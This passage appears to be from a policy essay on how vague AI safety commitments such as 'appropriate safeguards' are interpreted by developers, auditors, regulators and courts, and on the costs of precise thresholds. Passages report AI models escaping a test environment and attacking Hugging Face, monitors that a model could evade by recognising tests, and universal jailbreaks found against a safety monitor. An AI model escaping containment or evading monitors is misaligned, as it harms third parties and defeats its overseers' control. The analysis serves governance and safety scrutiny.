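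Monitoring real work helps because it samples the behaviour that matters. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes. But a clean monitoring record also needs an estimate of what share of incidents the monitors miss. If they catch only half, the number of clean tasks needed to support a given claim roughly doubles. If a model can evade them entirely, a clean record has the same weakness as clean test results from a model that recognises tests.

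### False precision and auditability

Critics of numerical estimates worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The objection has some force for AI. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, but the company later said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied partly on rough ones. Safety cases are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

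The main reply is that others can check a stated number. ODNI asks analysts to be clear about likelihood and timing partly because clarity "permits assessment for accuracy". Suppose a developer says before each of ten releases that it is 90% sure nobody will defeat its safeguards within three months. If somebody defeats them in four of the ten cases, the developer was probably overconfident, because four or more failures would happen only about 1% of the time if 90% were accurate. Ten statements of "high confidence" would be much harder for a critic to check.

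This reply is weaker for catastrophes, which are too rare to score. A year would usually pass without a disaster whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. An auditor can then check only how the developer reached its number, including the tests it ran, the failures it left out and the assumptions it made about attackers, but that is still worthwhile. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. But a numerical threshold with no credible method behind it would only hide the guesswork.

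Ranges answer much of the false-precision objection. Kent first tried to match numbers to 11 expressions, but settled on five broad bands because his evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. A developer can also give a broad range: "All 20 outside teams failed to defeat the safeguards in 100 hours each. Our safety staff estimate a 5–20% chance that a comparable team will succeed within three months of release." The first sentence reports the evidence. The second gives a judgement, along with who made it, how uncertain they are and a date by which results could count against it. A developer that can't defend even a range that wide has no basis for "high confidence" either.

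## Identifying who decides what "appropriate safeguards" means

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its safety framework under California law. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of safeguards to whoever interprets it, as "excessive" does in a ban on "excessive speed". A legislature usually knows which court will decide, but up to five decision-makers may have to interpret a developer's phrase, and they can disagree about the same model.

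| Who decides | When | What they know | Whom they answer to | Does the decision bind the next case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety committee | Before release | Almost everything the developer knows | The developer's executives | No |
| Outside auditor | Before release or at intervals | What the developer shows them | Usually the developer, as client | No |
| Regulator | Often after an incident | What the developer publishes or hands over | Voters or elected officials | Only if a statute lets it make binding regulations |
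| Judge | During a lawsuit | The evidence and arguments of both sides | Higher courts | An appeals court's legal rulings bind the courts below it |
| Jury | At the end of a trial | The evidence the judge admits | Nobody | No |

A developer may act on its own interpretation of "appropriate safeguards" for years before a jury considers the phrase. Most releases never lead to a lawsuit, so the interpretation chosen by the developer's committee is usually the only one.

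### The developer's own committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes the first decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's executives appoint the group's members and chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

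The group had to apply the phrase "sufficiently minimize" before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Testers had spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its automated monitors, using earlier models, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. These are methods of getting forbidden help that work across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity tasks, with up to 200 attempts at each request.

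The group still found the safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company expected new jailbreaks to be hard to discover, and thought it could detect their users and fix the flaws quickly. The judgement may have been sensible, since no single layer of protection had to stop every attack. But nobody could have predicted from the words "sufficiently minimize" that six universal jailbreaks would not delay a release.

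The framework doesn't require the group to treat the next model the same way, but OpenAI promises in it to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Someone with the power to demand those records could compare how the group interpreted the phrase for different models.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The same release led to a public argument about another part of the framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so without qualification in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. But according to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, though it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed all three of the company's main hacking tests. In the most realistic test, the model completed 80% of the simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for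 its predecessor.

The framework sets out the High cybersecurity threshold in a table with separate columns for capability, risk and safeguards. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", and lists no further condition. The risk column, however, describes what could happen if a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls did so "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a serious threat such as a cyberattack.

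OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as limiting the safeguards column. On this reading, a High model needed the misalignment safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating alone required the safeguards. It promised to make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions.

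The Midas Project, a watchdog that had also questioned Google about Deep Think, read the safeguards column literally. It claimed that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the framework that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

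This dispute was about ambiguity, whereas "appropriate" is mainly vague. The two readings lead to different results for a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex. One reading has to be wrong, and the rest of the document may show which.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard responds to the risk described beside it. But a separate table favours the critics. It already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity row would add little if it applied only to models with that autonomy.

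An appendix also lists ways to show that misalignment safeguards are adequate, including tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. A developer would never need to show this if the requirement didn't apply to models without long-range autonomy. Neither passage is conclusive, because the appendix is only illustrative and long documents often repeat themselves, but together they make the critics' reading the more natural one. Well before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggered such safeguards.

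The appendix also shows how the two readings differed in practice. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have complied by providing good evidence that the model lacked autonomy, whereas under its own reading it could proceed unless there was evidence that the model had autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed actions only after they happened, would not be adequate for a full safeguards report.

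The available evidence was mixed. American government testers saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of work, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had treated its doubts about the model's hacking ability as a reason for more safeguards, but it did not do the same with its doubts about the model's autonomy.

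The timing is a problem even if OpenAI described its original intention accurately. OpenAI announced what its promise meant in a document published with the release, when the stricter reading would have been expensive. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. When a developer interprets its own framework before a release, there is no opposing party to argue that the ambiguity should count against the developer.

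No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argues that the attacking models clearly had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were.

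The attack shows the danger of making safeguards depend on a developer's estimate of autonomy, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. On September 1, OpenAI was still using the existing framework while it prepared the revision.

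### Auditors and regulators

An outside auditor can challenge the developer's interpretation before anyone is hurt. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These protocols matter because an auditor who depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for future work, has reasons to avoid confronting it.

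An auditor with good access still needs criteria for what counts as "appropriate". If auditors use the developer's own criteria, they are only checking whether the developer did what it had decided to do. If they use stricter criteria, the developer can reply that it never promised to meet them. The same problem arises when a statute requires the audit, unless the statute also supplies the criteria. An auditor's opinion doesn't bind a court, but a developer that ignored an auditor's written warning would struggle to explain why to a jury.

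A regulator is more independent and can demand records, but may not get them. California's Attorney General, an elected official, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. No court has tested these claims yet.

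The lawsuit may never resolve the February dispute. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53, and its introduction is about the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating OpenAI after that attack.

An Attorney General's interpretation is only one side's argument until a court accepts it. A settlement binds the company that signs it, but other companies may follow it too. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how this happened with the privacy settlements of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States. Few of the FTC's privacy cases led to judicial opinions, yet lawyers studied the settlements almost as if they were precedents.

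A regulator that wants an enforceable order usually has to be more specific than the developer's commitment. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security program. The order didn't tell the company what to do, so a court could not fairly decide whether the company had disobeyed it. An order to maintain "appropriate safeguards" could fail for the same reason.

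### Two railway crossings

Judges can turn an open question about reasonable care into a rule. Two US Supreme Court decisions show why judges have become cautious about doing so. In both cases, a train hit a driver at a crossing, and the railway argued that the driver's own carelessness should defeat the claim.

In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train killed a driver who could not see it until he was very close to the track. His widow won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. He accepted that juries generally decide what care was due, but he thought that where the required conduct was clear, it should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

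This rule lasted seven years. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), parked boxcars blocked a truck driver's view of the track. He stopped, listened, heard nothing and drove slowly forward into the path of a train. The lower courts applied Holmes's rule and found against him without letting a jury decide. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look would probably have been useless, because a train could arrive while the driver walked back to his truck and started across. It could even be dangerous. The Supreme Court limited *Goodman* and returned the question to the jury.

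As precedents usually do, Holmes's rule saved later litigants the cost of arguing the same point again. But he had derived it from one railroad crossing, and it worked badly at another.

A court that fixed the meaning of "appropriate safeguards" could make the same mistake. After criminals used an online model to attack a hospital, for example, it might hold that every developer of a capable hacking model must monitor users' conversations in real time. That rule might be sound for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but a developer could not follow it for a model that people download and run on their own. A later court would have to make an exception or, like Cardozo, return the question to juries.

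### Why a verdict doesn't settle the phrase

Jurors typically announce who won and how much the plaintiff should receive, without giving reasons. Their decision about whether the defendant took reasonable care applies the law to one set of facts, so it creates no precedent. If the loser appeals on the ground that the evidence didn't support the verdict, the appeals court considers only whether reasonable jurors could have reached it. Two juries can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards, and both verdicts can stand.

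Suppose each jury has a 70% chance of finding a particular set of safeguards reasonable. The chance that ten separate juries would all find it reasonable is about 3%. After ten trials, developers would have a rough idea of the odds, which is useful for insurance and settlements, but they still wouldn't have a rule about which safeguards are enough.

An exception applies to repeated lawsuits against the same defendant. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed federal courts to bar a defendant from contesting an issue against a new plaintiff if it had already fully litigated that issue and lost. Many states have similar doctrines. If a jury specifically found that a developer's monitoring was careless, other victims of the same attack might be able to rely on that finding. But the Court warned that this could be unfair where earlier judgments conflict. The finding also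 wouldn't bind other developers, who weren't parties to the case, or decide whether different safeguards on the next model were adequate.

Others can learn more from a trial without a jury, because the judge usually has to explain the decision. Other courts may find the explanation persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Negligence per se and specific commands

A legislature, rather than a jury, can decide what reasonable care requires. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without a valid excuse can itself establish breach of duty. The statute must be meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred, and the plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the harm. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

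In *Eisenhuth v. Moneyhon* (1954), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that negligence per se applies only when a statute commands or forbids a specific act for the safety of others. If the statute states a rule of conduct "in general or abstract terms", the jury must decide whether the defendant used reasonable care.

For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour means jurors don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care. They would have to decide that themselves before finding that a driver broke a ban on "excessive" speed, so such a ban adds nothing.

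In practice, even in Ohio, an open-ended term doesn't settle whether negligence per se applies. In *Sikora v. Wenzel* (2000), the same court held that landlords are negligent per se if they violate certain statutory duties. One of these is to do whatever is "reasonably necessary" to keep housing fit and habitable, which sounds rather general. But the court excused landlords who neither knew nor should have known about the defect.

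If Anthropic had missed one of the tests it promised after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the lapse would have been evidence about its care but not negligence per se, because a private safety framework, however specific, is not a statute. Ohio doesn't even extend the doctrine to administrative rules. In *Chambers v. St. Mary's School* (1998), its Supreme Court treated a violation of the state building code as no more than evidence of negligence, partly because unelected officials had written the code. Courts have less reason to let a company's policy replace the jury's judgement than to let a public building code do so. The question is harder when a statute requires a company to follow its framework, because breaking the framework may then also violate the statute.

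### Waldron's defence of vague words

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that a law with open wording can still guide people well, by making them think about what to do. A driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed has to notice the rain, the traffic and the children near the road, and adjust to them. A fixed limit requires less thought. Waldron also thinks a law treats people with respect when it relies on their ability to reason about their own conduct.

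Waldron is more worried about how officials will apply such words. A driver may think carefully and still meet a police officer or a judge who weighs the same circumstances differently. Vague wording leaves room for the driver to use good judgement, but it also lets officials judge badly or treat similar people differently. This is a reason to be cautious about giving vague laws to officials whom nobody supervises closely, even if citizens can follow those laws.

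The first half of this argument applies fairly well to AI safety. Staff who have to decide what is "appropriate" may look for dangers that a checklist would miss. For example, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI identified the risk that an attacker could split a forbidden project into many harmless-looking requests, and called it under-studied. A fixed list of safeguards written in 2023 might well not have covered it.

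Waldron's worry about officials needs some adjustment, because a developer is the first to apply its own promise. The driver in his example didn't write the speed law and can't excuse himself from it by deciding that his speed was reasonable. A developer's committee can come close to excusing the developer in this way, and the committee works for a company that wants to release the model. The more immediate danger is therefore leniency, although a developer that acted carefully could still face a harsh jury years later.

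Waldron's defence applies to "appropriate safeguards" only if the developer's staff have done the thinking that the phrase calls for. A plaintiff can investigate this by asking which alternatives the committee considered, who objected and why the committee overruled them. A jury may find those questions easier than deciding in the abstract what was appropriate, and a developer with no record of its reasoning will struggle to answer them.

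## Calculating when a precise commitment is worth its cost

A developer that replaces "appropriate safeguards" with a definite threshold has to pay for the research needed to set it. Its staff then spend less time before each release working out what the promise requires, and the parties to a lawsuit spend less on arguing about it. Kaplow's 1992 article weighs these costs in a simple three-stage model. First, a lawmaker writes a command as either a rule or a standard. Second, people decide whether to take advice about what it requires, and then act. Third, if someone's action causes harm and leads to a lawsuit, a court applies the command.

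The comparison depends on five quantities:

- *k*, the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard
- *c*, the extra cost of advice about each decision under a standard
- *e*, the extra cost of deciding each lawsuit under a standard
- *n*, the number of decisions the command covers
- *p*, the probability that a decision causes harm that leads to a lawsuit

The lawmaker pays *k* only once, but *c* recurs with every decision and *e* with every lawsuit. If people take advice under either form, a rule costs more than a standard only if:

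*k* > *nc* + *npe*

The right side is the extra cost of advice for *n* decisions plus the extra cost of the *np* lawsuits that follow on average. Only these costs matter here, because people who take advice learn the same thing, and so behave the same way, under a rule or a standard.

If nobody takes legal advice under either a rule or a standard, the rule saves money only in court, and it costs more than the standard if *k* > *npe*. This may be true of hobbyists who modify a downloadable model, since few of them will hire a lawyer.

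The most important case is when people find out what the law requires under a rule but not under a standard. Looking up a speed limit takes almost no effort, whereas a legal opinion on what a jury would call "excessive" is expensive and may be wrong, so most drivers guess. Under a rule, some people who would have taken too little care take more, and others stop avoiding harmless conduct that they wrongly thought was illegal. These changes can make a rule worth having even if it increases total legal costs.

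Kaplow therefore warns against treating heavy spending on compliance as proof that a law is too detailed. If the law sets complicated rules about routes for transporting hazardous substances, most drivers will ignore them, while companies that carry such loads every day will study them closely. These companies may spend a lot on legal advice because the information is worth the money to them.

### A worked example

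The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that choosing a defensible threshold costs $20 million more than writing "appropriate safeguards". The vague phrase adds $0.3 million in advice costs to each release decision and $5 million to each lawsuit, and one decision in 100 leads to a lawsuit. One developer might use the threshold alone for 40 decisions, or the industry might use it for 200.

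| Extra cost, in $ millions | One developer, 40 decisions | Industry, 200 decisions | Industry, 200 decisions, five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule (*k*) | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Advice under the standard (*nc*) | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Lawsuits under the standard (*npe*) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total for the standard | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| Cheaper form | Standard | Rule | Standard |

Each decision under the rule saves $0.35 million, so the threshold has to cover at least 58 decisions to pay for itself. In the last column, the industry has to work out the threshold from scratch five times because AI keeps changing. Over 200 decisions, the rule would still save money with three thresholds, but not with four. The rule does better if revisions cost less than the original work. At $10 million per revision, the original and four revisions would cost $60 million, and the rule would still be cheaper.

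Most of the saving comes from advice rather than litigation, so the rarity of catastrophic lawsuits is a weaker argument against precision. Even if nobody sued, a shared threshold would save $60 million on advice over 200 decisions.

But developers may not buy the advice if they don't expect lawsuits. If the chance of being sued is 1%, spending $0.3 million to remove the risk is worth it only if a lawsuit would cost the developer more than $30 million. A large developer facing a possible billion-dollar claim would buy the advice, but a small company adapting someone else's model might just guess what the commitment requires.

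Suppose that developers do guess under the standard, and that one guess in 20 is wrong. If each wrong guess causes $8 million of avoidable harm or pointless delay, the average loss is $0.4 million per decision. Under the rule, developers pay $0.05 million per decision to check the threshold and avoid these mistakes. The rule costs $22 million over 40 decisions, compared with $18 million for the standard, but $30 million over 200 decisions, compared with $90 million. Bad decisions account for $80 million of that $90 million, and lawsuits for the other $10 million.

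### How many decisions a threshold covers

Rules are more worthwhile when the situations they govern come up often, because a rule is drafted once and applied to many decisions. Kaplow's example is waste from dry cleaning and car maintenance. Many small businesses produce the same few fluids, and it would be wasteful for each to commission its own study of how to dispose of them. If hardly anyone uses a chemical, most of the situations a detailed rule would cover may never arise.

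The calculation should count decisions rather than court cases. There may be few cases because people comply, harm is unlikely or the parties settle. Conversely, courts hear many negligence disputes that involve unusual facts, and a rule written for one of them might never apply again.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the number of releases by forecasting how many models each year would use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest training run to date. The median forecast was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. If each model requires one decision, a shared threshold with the costs in the example would break even in about four years at 15 models a year, less than two years at 35, and almost ten years at 6.

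However, a model usually requires more than one decision. A developer may have to decide separately on internal use, a limited release, a wide release and a major update. At four decisions per model, 15 models a year would require 60 decisions, enough to recover the cost within a year. But these decisions can be added together only if one threshold suits them all. A limit designed for a model that stays on the developer's computers may be useless for one that anyone can download.

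Regular audits would also favour precision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. If auditors had to apply "appropriate safeguards" at every release, and the vagueness added $0.5 million to each audit, a developer with 40 decisions would face another $20 million. The total cost of the standard would rise from $14 million to $34 million, making the developer's own threshold worth writing.

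### Thresholds that go out of date

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, add obsolescence to the analysis. They treat precision as a matter of degree and ask how much of it maximises:

*NV* − *F* − *NC*

Suppose courts apply a law *N* times. Each application has an average value of *V* and costs *C*, and writing the law costs *F*. More detail raises *V* and lowers *C*, but it also raises *F*. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the cost of writing a little more equals the benefit over all *N* applications.

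The best amount of detail in a law increases when courts apply it more often. It decreases when the world changes faster, because detailed terms lose their value sooner. In a booming field like AI, both happen at once, so the best amount of detail can go up or down. AI's rapid change therefore doesn't establish that commitments should be vague. The answer depends on how the rate of change compares with the number of decisions a threshold will cover before it fails.

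Fon and Parisi test their model against European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the area of law that includes negligence. They suggest that the industrial revolution had made older, more specific tort rules obsolete. Property law was also unsettled after the end of feudalism. Its provisions rose from 194 in the French code to 278 in the Italian code of 1865 and 442 in the German code of 1900.

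The property figures fit the theory fairly well, but the tort figures are weaker evidence. France had barely begun to industrialise in 1804, while Germany in 1900 was a major industrial country and had 30 tort provisions. Perhaps accidents had become so common by then that frequency outweighed obsolescence. But when frequency and obsolescence both increase, the theory allows either more or fewer provisions, so it is easy to explain the numbers afterwards. Counting articles is also a crude way to measure precision.

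Thresholds for training computation are a more direct example of a number that becomes outdated. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. About 30 publicly available models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This growth is not a problem if the danger at that level stays the same, but if the threshold was meant to identify an exceptional group of models, it becomes more overinclusive every year.

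The same kind of number can become underinclusive, as Anthropic's fourfold trigger could. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites computation used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, as a proxy that went wrong. A limit on pre-training alone misses improvements a developer makes in later stages.

A developer can sometimes avoid rewriting a threshold by defining it relative to something that changes over time. Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 models a year stays fairly stable because they define the group relative to the largest training run. This stability helps auditors plan their workload, but a relative threshold tracks a model's rank rather than its danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after its rivals have become ten times larger.

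Many frameworks also measure risk against a changing baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts mature industries, which usually judge risk within a stable baseline, with AI developers, which increasingly judge how much risk a model adds, using different baselines. If a developer compares its model with whatever is already available, each competitor's release can change the result. The developer then has to work out again what the threshold means, even though its wording is the same. A fixed comparison, such as OpenAI's with the tools of 2021, avoids this repeated work.

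### Leaving the drafting to a court

The basic inequality assumes that people have to interpret a standard afresh every time. If the first court ruling settles its meaning, later decision-makers can follow the ruling as they would a rule. Let *m* be the number who act before that ruling. Writing a rule at the start then costs more than using a standard only if:

*k* > *mc* + *e*

With the invented figures, a standard is cheaper than the rule if a court rules on it within the first 50 decisions. But if each decision has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit, the chance of any lawsuit in those 50 decisions is only about 40%, and a court may then take years to resolve it. On average, the first lawsuit would come after about 100 decisions. If the ruling also came at that point, the standard would cost $35 million, which is half its cost without a precedent but still more than the rule.

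Even this may underestimate the cost of waiting. Kaplow points out that when a court sets a precedent, somebody still has to formulate the rule. If the court investigates as thoroughly as the original drafter would have, *e* for that first case will be close to *k*, and the inequality can't hold. Waiting can still make sense if the court will know more than the drafter. But a single case adds only one data point, and Kaplow suggests that commissioning a study at the start may be a better way to get the information.

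The precedent version applies only if a ruling binds later courts and decision-makers can find out about it. An appeals court's answer to a legal question, such as whether developers owe a duty of care to the victims of criminals who use their models, may meet both conditions within its own state. A jury's verdict that certain safeguards were unreasonable sets no precedent. For most disputes about "appropriate safeguards", *nc* + *npe* is therefore the better estimate, although publicity about early verdicts might reduce *c* somewhat.

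### When knowledge of the risk is growing

In Kaplow's model, the rule and the standard have the same content. This simplification is reasonable if drafters and courts know about the same amount. But a court may know far more about an AI risk than the developer did when setting the threshold.

Suppose that an outdated threshold causes an average of *w* in extra harm or wasted precaution per decision, compared with a standard that people apply using current knowledge. The rule then costs more if:

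*k* + *nw* > *nc* + *npe*

In the example, if *w* is more than $0.35 million, the rule is worse however many decisions it covers, because each additional decision adds more in mistake costs than it saves in legal costs.

However, *w* should include only knowledge that could have improved the developer's decision. A court in 2030 may understand a model's dangers much better than anyone did at its release in 2027, but the developer couldn't have acted on that understanding. Negligence also generally depends on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The relevant gap is therefore between what the developer knew when it set the threshold and what a careful developer would have known at release. If the developer reviews its thresholds every few months, the gap can be small.

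This supports Kaplow's reply that the prospect of change reduces a rule's value but doesn't eliminate it. Legislators often revise tax codes, and taxpayers still benefit from knowing this year's rates. Similarly, a temporary threshold can guide releases until it is replaced.

The objection is stronger when nobody can yet justify a number. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. For each method of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the result with and without AI. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. In the model, *k* would have to include research that nobody has done.

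Their cyber calculation has more evidence behind it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. They chose many of the other inputs themselves, for illustration. An auditor could see which assumptions to challenge in a threshold built this way, but the threshold wouldn't yet be reliable enough to decide close cases.

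A developer could make a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" now and add a precise threshold when it has enough evidence. This follows the reasoning in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, which treats the timing of a law as an investment decision. The paper concludes that lawmakers in highly innovative fields gain information by waiting, but that they need to wait less when the law is less precise.

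That plan works only if the developer eventually writes the threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic identified cyber operations as a possible serious risk but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 without resolving the question, so it continued to test for the risk but had no policy commitment that would trigger safeguards. A developer that defers a threshold should commit to a date for either setting it or explaining why it still can't.

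### What a developer pays and what society pays

Kaplow counts everyone's costs, but a developer mostly counts its own. In the example, a developer with 40 decisions would spend $20 million on a threshold and save at most $14 million, or less if plaintiffs and courts would have borne some of the litigation costs, so it would choose the vague phrase. But if five such developers split the cost of one shared threshold, each could pay $4 million and save up to $14 million.

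Each developer would still prefer to let a competitor do the research needed to set a threshold and then copy the result. Copying has limits, because companies often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But anyone can read a published threshold and its reasoning for free, so the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. This is a reason for several developers to share the cost, or for a public body to fund the work.

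Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. But Fon and Parisi's model suggests that laws should be less detailed when they are difficult to amend, because every revision requires coordination. A developer can rewrite its own framework in a week, but an industry threshold may need agreement from companies that want different things. If that raises the cost of each version from $20 million to $30 million, 200 decisions will pay for only two versions instead of three.

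A developer also has to consider what a precise threshold might stop it from doing. Suppose a threshold would delay one release by a month and cost the developer $50 million in profit. Society would lose less than that if customers could use a competitor's model in the meantime, and it would gain whatever safety the delay provided. Under a vague commitment to "appropriate safeguards", the developer might persuade itself that the model was ready on time and avoid the loss.

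Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which a company with strict, checkable thresholds comes under pressure to match a rival whose thresholds are weaker or harder to verify. Cheaper research wouldn't solve this problem, because even if the developer got a well-supported threshold for free, it would still have a $50 million incentive not to adopt it.

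## Predicting how a developer acts when the legal line is uncertain

A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to guess how much risk a court would later accept. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) model how a profit-maximising company acts on such a guess. They find that uncertainty can make the company take too much care or too little, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

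In the model, a company chooses a level of risk, *x*. For an AI developer, this might be the risk that remains after it has added safeguards, so a higher *x* means less care. More risk benefits the developer, for example by letting it release a model sooner, and *B*(*x*) is the size of that benefit. *L*(*x*) is the expected harm to other people. The best level for society, *x*∗, makes *B*(*x*) − *L*(*x*) as large as possible. At that level, a little more risk would benefit the developer exactly as much as it would cost everyone else:

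*B*′(*x*∗) = *L*′(*x*∗)

The prime marks mean the rate at which each quantity changes as *x* rises.

After an accident, a court decides how much risk reasonable care allowed, and the developer is liable if it exceeded that level. If the developer knew in advance that this level was *x*∗, it would choose exactly *x*∗. Taking less risk would reduce its profit without saving it any damages, and taking more would mean paying for harm that exceeded the extra profit.

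But a developer usually knows only a range within which the line might fall. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the line is below *x*, which is also the chance that the developer will be liable. If a liable developer has to pay for all the harm, it chooses *x* to maximise:

*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*)

The rate of change of this expression is *B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*). At *x*∗, *B*′ equals *L*′, so the developer's incentive to take a little more risk is:

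[1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗) − *F*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗)

The developer takes more risk than is best for society (undercompliance) if the result is positive, and less (overcompliance) if it is negative.

The first term comes from the chance of escaping liability. A little more risk adds *L*′ to the expected harm, but with probability 1 − *F* somebody else bears that added harm. The second term comes from the effect of risk on the chance of liability. Suppose a developer would owe $100 million if a court found it negligent, and an extra safeguard would reduce the chance of that finding by five percentage points. The safeguard would save the developer at least $5 million in expected damages, even if it prevented only $1 million of harm.

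### A worked example

Let *B* = 20*x* − *x*² and *L* = *x*². Then *B*′ = 20 − 2*x* and *L*′ = 2*x*, and these are equal at *x*∗ = 5. Suppose the court's line is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 − *w* and 5 + *w*, so that a larger *w* means more uncertainty. At *x* = 5, the chance of liability is one half, and it rises by 1/(2*w*) for each extra unit of risk. The incentive is therefore:

½ × 10 − 25/(2*w*) = 5 − 12.5/*w*

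This is negative if *w* is less than 2.5 and positive if *w* is more. With *w* = 1, for instance, *F*(*x*) is (*x* − 4)/2, and the developer's expected profit is highest at about 4.4. The table gives the developer's choice for several ranges, under this rule for damages and a different one.

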